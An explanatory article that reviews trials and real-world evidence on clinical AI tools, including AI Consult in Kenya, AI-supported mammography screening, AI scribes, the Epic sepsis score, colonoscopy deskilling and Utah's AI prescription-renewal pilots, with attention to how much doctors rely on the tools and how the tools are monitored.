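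Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a reduction of a quarter. Improving decisions may also make little difference in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen there get better without treatment.

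The trial provides even less evidence about serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital. With so few events, chance alone often produces a gap of five or six, so a tool that prevented a quarter of them would look much like one that prevented none. Detecting modest effects on such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to AI Consult. By the rule of three, finding no such harms in 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 1,560. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so at that rate the tool would seriously harm about 230 patients a year. Nothing in the trial suggests harm on that scale, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

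### Good alerts that clinicians did not follow

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, were neutral about 40, and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response to the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

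These totals show that under-reliance was common. The panel considered 716 decisions unjustified. Clinicians fully complied with the advice in only 195 cases, so they disregarded at least part of it in at least 521 of these decisions. At most 82 of those involved advice that the panel had not rated as good. This leaves at least 439 of the 1,000 cases in which clinicians did not fully follow good advice and, in the panel's view, had no good reason.

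The panel may have been too strict. It worked from written records, whereas a clinician might have known that the patient could not pay for a test or had already refused it. Clinicians who only partly followed an alert may also have done the important thing it recommended and left out the rest. But these explanations are unlikely to account for all 439 cases.

Alert fatigue is one possible cause. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, 45% of visits with AI Consult initially produced a red output, which triggered a pop-up reserved for serious concerns. By the end, 35% still did. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the pop-up.

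Although clinicians often disregarded the alerts, their records improved. Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used AI rated 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness.

The software let clinicians copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. When Agweyu and colleagues examined particular decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure, they found no clear benefit, though some of those comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM.

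Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so AI Consult avoided the usual problem of clinicians spending much extra time reviewing a tool's work. The trade-off was that clinicians could easily dismiss its output.

### The earlier study of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors in a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

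The two studies mostly agree on the outcomes they both measured. Both found better records, and neither found a clear benefit to patients. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fewer errors might not make patients noticeably healthier, because most of what reviewers count as an error evidently has no visible effect within two weeks. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. If this was a 13% relative reduction, reviewers must have found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Errors such as an unnecessary antibiotic or untreated high blood pressure can still do harm later.

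Encouragement to use the tool may explain some of the remaining difference. In the 2025 study, the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively promoting it. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use it, because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions. Penda had also offered an older version since early 2024, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from the AI, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

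Both studies have ties to companies with a stake in the results. Several researchers on the 2025 study worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but had no role in the randomised trial. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Discharge papers drafted by AI

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of AI drafting at a children's emergency department. For 153 children going home, researchers randomly chose whether the discharge papers would be put together from standard templates or drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers. A doctor reviewed every draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

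The errors were the LLM's own, and how many the doctors caught depended on the kind:

| Error in the AI's draft | Number | Corrected by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Added a statement that the child's record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Expanded an abbreviation wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

With so few errors, the true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 95% for the unsupported statements and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who has just seen a child will probably notice if the draft mentions a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it replaces something that was in the record with a plausible medical term. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and a doctor who skims the draft may notice only that the term is of the kind they expected.

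Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in the signed versions, so a hospital that tracked edits would have wrongly concluded that they were checking carefully. Yesil suggests comparing the AI's original drafts with the signed versions to find the errors that remain.

Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring about the typical draft, but with only 58 documents, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 20. The trial's main question was whether the AI drafts helped families understand the instructions better, and they did not. The LLM also made 44 errors of these two kinds in only 58 drafts, so the trial does not show how well doctors would check a tool that rarely makes mistakes.

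### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Good advice from a medical AI helps doctors only if they see it. Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several LLMs, in a busy hospital emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two units working side by side, only one of which had the system. Experts considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

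Use of the system nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour of a shift also lowered a doctor's odds of opening it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which explains only part of it. Tiredness within a shift does not explain why doctors used the system less in the fourth week than in the first, since they presumably started their shifts equally fresh in both weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the system was good for. The odds of their using it were about three times as high when they consulted radiology. Crowding in the department may also vary over the hours of a shift.

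Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department in both units. Low use would reduce any average benefit. If the system saved ten minutes whenever a doctor opened it, but doctors opened it for 30% of patients, the average saving would be three minutes. The study compared two units instead of assigning patients at random, so differences between the units could also have hidden an effect.

The first version of AI Consult had a similar weakness. Clinicians had to click a button to get its advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically, so clinicians saw the red alerts, but in the Kenyan trial they still disregarded much of the advice.

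### Sorting mammograms by risk

Breast screening has produced the clearest evidence that AI can save doctors' time without making care worse. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this means that radiologists, who are in short supply, interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

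The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

In the AI group, about 90% of the mammograms had one reading and the high-risk 10% had two. For every 1,000 women, that makes 900 plus 200 readings, or 1,100 instead of 2,000. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% that the trial measured.

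*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers are often aggressive, so their number is an important test of whether screening works. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

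| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers at screening with almost the same rate of false positives. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it increased the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI met this criterion. But the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. ecancer presents it as an established benefit, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes it as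 non-significant.

The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences favour the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues report them descriptively, not as a formal test.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If every additional cancer would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the two numbers should have been about the same. Some of the gap may be chance. The next screening would probably have found some of the additional cancers, in which case AI found them earlier. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating those women would only harm them. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it would also inflate the 80.5% figure, because each one counts as a success.

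The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but not decisive, since some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. The next screening round should help distinguish the two, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should remain to be found in the AI group.

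### What sorting can and cannot do

Sorting mammograms by risk score sends most of the radiologists' second readings to the group that contains most of the cancers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare, and sorting makes cancer much more common among the high-risk images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software version used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms and found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had received the top score. Suppose 1,000 mammograms include six detectable cancers and 100 of the mammograms get the top score. Those 100 would include about five of the cancers, or one for every 19 mammograms, and the other 900 would include fewer than one.

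The disadvantage is that only one radiologist reads those 900 images. Cancer is even rarer than usual in them, and a low score may reassure the radiologist. MASAI suggests that the gains outweigh this risk, at least for the moderately to highly experienced radiologists who took part.

Sorting works less well for the cancers that screening tends to miss. In the Norwegian data, only 45.0% of interval cancers received the top score, so a system like MASAI's would send most of them to a single reader. A newer version of the software raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score to 93.5% but left the share of interval cancers almost unchanged at 44.5%. Not all of the lower scores were software errors, since ecancer reports that radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, which suggests that most were not visible or had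 not yet developed.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that AI could read low-risk images alone. It also tested only one AI system, with one type of mammography machine, in one country. *AuntMinnie* reported in early 2026 that MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with results. Others are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

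### Other ways to divide screening work

Other studies have given the AI different jobs:

| Study | How it used AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Sorted images for one or two radiologists and marked suspicious spots | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Helped a single radiologist | 5.70 and 5.01 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Supported radiologists in the national programme | 6.7 and 5.7 |
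| Danish national programme | Supported double reading | 8.2 and 7.0 |

The figures for Germany and Denmark come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Denmark's programme also reduced false positives from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading work by about a third. Only MASAI assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of the gains elsewhere. The consistent gains are still good evidence that AI finds more cancers, but they don't settle the question about overdiagnosis.

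Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested whether AI could replace a radiologist. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the limit the researchers had set for counting it as no worse. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results before giving their own. This kept the AI from influencing the first human reading. If the AI's score was high enough, radiologists discussed the case even if none of them had flagged it.

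The review calculates an average effect for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using that average. Adding AI to a single radiologist, replacing a radiologist with AI and using AI to sort cases are different policies, and a hospital needs to know the effect of the one it plans to adopt.

AI can also direct a scarce test to the patients most likely to need it. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds more breast cancers than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out women who had a normal mammogram but a high estimated risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among these women was more than five times lower in those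 who had an MRI than in those who did not. This shows that the scan helps the women AI selected, but not that AI selects women better than another method would, such as choosing those with dense breast tissue.

In this arrangement, an AI error has limited consequences. A woman the AI wrongly selects has an unnecessary scan, which may lead to further tests, and a woman it wrongly passes over gets the same care as before. The programme can be useful without anyone checking the AI's individual choices.

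### Why doctors ignored good advice here and followed bad advice in experiments

Experiments with planted errors mostly found doctors following wrong advice, while the Kenyan clinicians often disregarded good advice. This is partly because the two groups saw different amounts of wrong advice. If researchers make 30% to 50% of the advice wrong, doctors have many chances to over-rely on it. Of the Kenyan alerts that experts reviewed, only 42 in 1,000 were unsafe or inappropriate. Even if clinicians had followed all 42, disregarding good advice would have been about ten times as common as following bad advice. Because the clinicians saw so little bad advice, the trial is weak evidence that they resist it.

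Doctors in an experiment also have little to do except consider the advice. In the emergency department, other patients were waiting and doctors could leave the tool closed. The MASAI radiologists had less choice, because the software had already set how many people would read each mammogram. That may be one reason the savings in reading time were so large and dependable.

The timing of the advice also matters. AI Consult comments on a decision that the clinician has already written down and may have explained to the patient, whereas in many of the planted-error experiments, doctors saw the AI's answer while they were still deciding. People who have already committed to a decision may find it easier to dismiss advice, whether it is right or wrong. The intensive-care physicians in the Imperial College simulation also chose first, and they stopped most of the unsafe recommendations but many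 of the safe ones too.

Effort could explain both patterns. Accepting an AI's diagnosis or leaving its draft unchanged takes no work, so a busy doctor will tend to over-rely on it. The same doctor will tend to under-rely on a red alert, because following it may mean asking more questions, ordering a test or changing a prescription. None of these trials tested this idea directly, and effort cannot be the only explanation, since the emergency doctors took the trouble to delete most of the unsupported statements.

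If the idea is right, Penda could get clinicians to follow more alerts by making the advice easier to carry out, for example with a button that orders the recommended test. They would probably follow more bad alerts too. At the rates the panel found, there are about 22 good alerts for every unsafe or inappropriate one, so the change would be worthwhile unless the average bad alert did far more harm than the average good one prevented.

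## What routine use has shown

Routine use can reveal harms too rare for a randomised trial to detect, because popular tools are used in millions of visits. But hospitals keep records to treat patients and send bills, so the records often lack the information researchers need.

Software logs show how often doctors open a tool, edit its drafts or dismiss its alerts, but not whether they were right to. In an audit, reviewers compare a sample of the tool's output with a recording or the patient's full medical record, which can reveal errors that the doctors missed. Before-and-after studies usually have no control group, so anything else that changed when the hospital installed the tool can look like the tool's effect.

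Incident reports are the hardest to interpret, because an error appears in them only if someone notices it, suspects the tool and takes the time to report it. Suppose a hospital receives 10 reports about a tool in its first year and 40 in its second. The tool may have become worse, doctors may have used it four times as often, or a news story may have prompted staff to report problems they used to ignore. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how often doctors used the tool and what share of its errors staff reported.

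### Scribes and drafted messages

The Permanente Medical Group, a large physicians' group in California, was an early user of AI scribes. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Tierney and colleagues (2025) estimate that the software saved its doctors 15,791 hours over about 2.6 million visits. That is about 22 seconds per visit, or seven minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a saving of similar size from a randomised trial. The trial assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, or just under half a minute on a five-minute note. The other cut it by 1.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

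Time spent on a note includes reading and correcting the draft, so these savings already account for whatever checking the doctors did. A doctor who spent another 30 seconds checking each draft would lose the whole saving.

Doctors may value scribes for other reasons. Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians in six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share reporting burnout fell from 52% to 39%. The study had no control group, so some of that fall may reflect the novelty of the tool or the hopes of people who had agreed to try it.

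*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) separates serious errors from trivial ones, unlike the earlier finding that 70% of notes contained errors. Clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with consultation transcripts and classed an error as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

| Error | Total | Major | Major errors per 10 notes |
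|---|---|---|---|
| Statement the transcript did not support | 191 | 84 | about 2 |
| Statement missing from the note | 1,712 | 286 | about 6 |

Major omissions were more than three times as common as major fabrications. The test included experimental versions of the software, so these are not the error rates of any particular product in use today. Some of the researchers worked for a company that makes an AI scribe.

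AI-drafted replies to patients have saved even less time. Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* that clinicians used the drafts for about 20% of their replies and did not reply any faster. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and wrote longer replies. Both studies used early models. Current models probably write better drafts, but doctors still have to read each one to check it.

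Some drafts need no changes, so sending one unedited is not necessarily careless. The worry is unedited drafts that contain errors, which hospital logs do not identify. Biro and colleagues (2025) therefore planted errors in four of 18 drafts in a simulation with 20 primary care physicians, reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Each faulty draft was sent unedited by 35% to 45% of the physicians.

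### The Epic sepsis score

Epic, whose record-keeping software runs in many American hospitals, made a sepsis alert that hospitals adopted before any peer-reviewed evaluation. The alert combined data from the patient's record into a score that the software updated throughout the stay. Because the score came with software hospitals already had, they could switch it on easily.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the score flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. An alert could most help the patients with sepsis whose doctors were slow to give antibiotics. The score identified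 183 of these patients, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Even these results may overstate the score's accuracy. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024), another team at Michigan, measured how often a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not, where 50% would be no better than chance. The figure was 87% for scores from the whole stay but 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors order tests and drugs when they suspect sepsis, and those orders go into the record the software uses. A score can therefore look accurate because it reflects the doctor's own suspicion, which makes it of little use as a warning to that doctor.

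Epic revised its sepsis score in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training helps the model account for differences between hospitals, but even a well-fitted model will give many false alarms for a condition that affects only 7% of patients.

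TREWS, another system that some hospitals use, had better results in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022). After adjustment, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomize which alerts got a quick response. Clinicians may have responded fastest to patients with clear symptoms and no other conditions, who would have done better anyway.

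### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who get used to this help do worse without it.

Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted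 the study. He told Rogelberg (2025) that over-reliance on AI may be partly to blame.

Other changes could account for some of the fall. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, as adenomas are much more common in older people and in men, but they could not adjust for everything that affects how many adenomas patients have. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have helped rule out these explanations. No replication appears to have been published.

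Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may still have known what an adenoma looks like but stopped searching as hard because they had come to expect a marker on the screen. The study can't show whether this happened or they lost skill. If they had only stopped searching as hard, reminding them that the AI is off might restore much of their performance, whereas lost skill would take practice to repair.

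Either would weaken a doctor's ability to catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 75 of 100 growths, an AI finds 80, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 5. If the doctor's detection falls by a fifth, as in Poland, the doctor alone finds about 60, and together they miss 8. They still find far more than the doctor used to find alone, so a hospital watching its average results would see little reason for concern. But the number of growths that both miss has risen by 60%, and when the software is down, the doctor misses 40 instead of 25.

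Doctors who train with AI from the start may never develop the skill to work well without it, as Bainbridge feared for the next generation of plant operators. A study comparing doctors before and after they adopt AI could not detect this, because these doctors have never practised without it.

### Injuries after sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI in 2021 to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the system's use after that change.

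In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of those injuries allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

Two of the patients had strokes and sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in June 2022, and her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured an artery that supplies the brain. The same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the AI to any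 injury. Both cases were ongoing when Reuters reported on them.

No court has found that AI caused these strokes. The surgeon could have made a mistake while the display was correct, or the display could have been wrong for a reason unrelated to AI. The surgeon had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The AI Incident Database also lists the Ralph case, as *Incident 1436*, but that entry draws on Reuters and is not independent confirmation.

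An FDA recall record provides firmer evidence that the display could be wrong. According to the record, the system showed the tip of one surgical instrument in the wrong place when running certain versions of the software, which could lead to harms including leaking spinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull. But the instrument was a curette, a scraping tool, while both lawsuits concern operations to widen the sinus with a balloon. The stated reason for the recall does not mention AI.

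The jump in reports, from fewer than three a year before the change to about 25 a year after it, is suggestive but hard to interpret. The FDA's figures do not include the number of operations, and if surgeons used the system nine times as often after the change, the rate of reports per operation would be about the same. The agency also sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

Reports about other devices have the same weaknesses. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. In 16 of the reports, people said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion,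 but it also had data that the people filing the reports may have lacked.

Recalls are better evidence because a recall means someone has confirmed a fault. Reuters describes a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

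### Eye screening without a doctor

Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy has been used without anyone reviewing each case since 2018, when the FDA authorised a system then called IDx-DR. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another screening in a year, or reports that the images are too poor to judge.

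*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reported that the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would refer 87 of them and miss the other 13. It would also refer about 84 people without it. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

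Even when nobody checks its results, a tool that misses 13 in 100 cases can find more disease than referral to an eye specialist, because many referred patients never go. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to have the AI examination at their clinic visit or to get a referral. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred. At that rate, even a perfect specialist would find only about 22 of every 100 cases.

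The task also suits a machine working alone. The disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's screening may catch what this year's missed. A false alarm leads to a specialist appointment, not directly to treatment.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to try a new product. Doctronic, an AI company, began a pilot in January 2026 under a 12-month agreement. The terms appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

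Patients ask Doctronic's system to renew a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It verifies their identity and prescription, asks about their health, and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances. The system is permitted to handle 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic excluded all injectable drugs as a precaution.

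Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot in Utah has three phases. In phase 1, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. In phase 2, the AI can send renewals directly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in this phase. Phase 3 relies on random sampling.

Doctronic could originally enter phase 2 after 250 renewals in total. Across 192 drugs, that averages little more than one renewal per drug, so the AI could have started working alone with drugs it had never handled. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a stricter rule, under which each group of medicines needs 250 renewals and the office must approve the move. The state also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used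 in headache pills, from the list. By the rule of three, even 250 renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%.

### What the physicians who checked the renewals found

Before the launch, Doctronic's data showed that its AI matched physicians' decisions in more than 99% of cases, a state spokesperson said in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Agreement was lower in the pilot itself. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives percentages for the first five months, which would mean the following for every 1,000 requests:

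| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information and often considered the renewal appropriate. At least one physician found the AI's recommendations acceptable 97% of the time. That leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither physician would have approved on the information the AI had gathered.

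The 97% figure is generous because only rejected renewals got a second review, which could only raise the approval rate. Nobody re-examined the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved, so any wrong approvals among them would have been missed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and automation bias could have raised their agreement because they were judging a recommendation the AI had already made. A better test would have independent physicians decide on the same requests without seeing the AI's answer. The state has started an outside evaluation.

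Some disagreement is normal, however. According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. A physician may also want another laboratory result before renewing a drug even when renewing it without one would not have hurt the patient. About three months into the pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system did find possible weaknesses, and the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

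The AI's caution limits that benefit. It passed 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians thought nearly a third of those could have been renewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would save more physician time, but the AI would probably also approve more renewals that a physician should have seen. The state says it is in no hurry to make the AI less cautious.

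### Objections and present status

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot and saying that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it vets each company's safety plan thoroughly. The pilot continued, and the state and the board formed a joint working group.

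Utah can relax only its own rules. Federal law also restricts AI prescribing, but according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase 1, so the "autonomous" system had not yet renewed a prescription on its own. Its record so far covers only work done under complete human review. The state says the pilot runs from October 2025 to October 2026 and that any extension requires a new decision, but its published answers do not announce one.

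Utah has approved a test of an app from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne treatments, based on photos of the face and answers to set questions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes without prior approval, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. Later, physicians will review only a weekly sample.

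Starting a drug is usually riskier than continuing one, but Nolla's system can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or are under 18. A wrong choice is therefore more likely to irritate someone's skin than to put them in hospital. As a general rule, the state is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

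### Monitoring after installation

When nobody reviews each case, someone has to monitor the tool's overall performance. The quickest way is to track how often it raises an alert, which doesn't require knowing the right answer for each case. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Epic's sepsis score began flagging far more patients because the mix of patients had changed, even though the software was the same. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

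A tool can keep issuing alerts at a steady rate while flagging the wrong patients, so the hospital also has to compare its predictions with what happened to patients. This is hard because a correct alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. If a doctor responds to a sepsis warning with antibiotics and the patient recovers before meeting the criteria for sepsis, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Some hospitals first run a tool without showing staff its alerts, so that they can compare its predictions with outcomes it did not affect. They could repeat this later by hiding the alerts for a small random group of patients, but only if they thought it ethical to withhold a warning that might be right.

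Reviewers can check a random sample of scribe notes and prescriptions, but may miss rare errors. If one renewal in 5,000 were dangerous, a 10% sample would include, on average, one dangerous case per 50,000 renewals. Utah therefore also requires companies running pilots like Nolla's to report a severe injury within 24 hours, after which physicians must go back to reviewing every case. This safeguard works only if someone connects the injury to the prescription.

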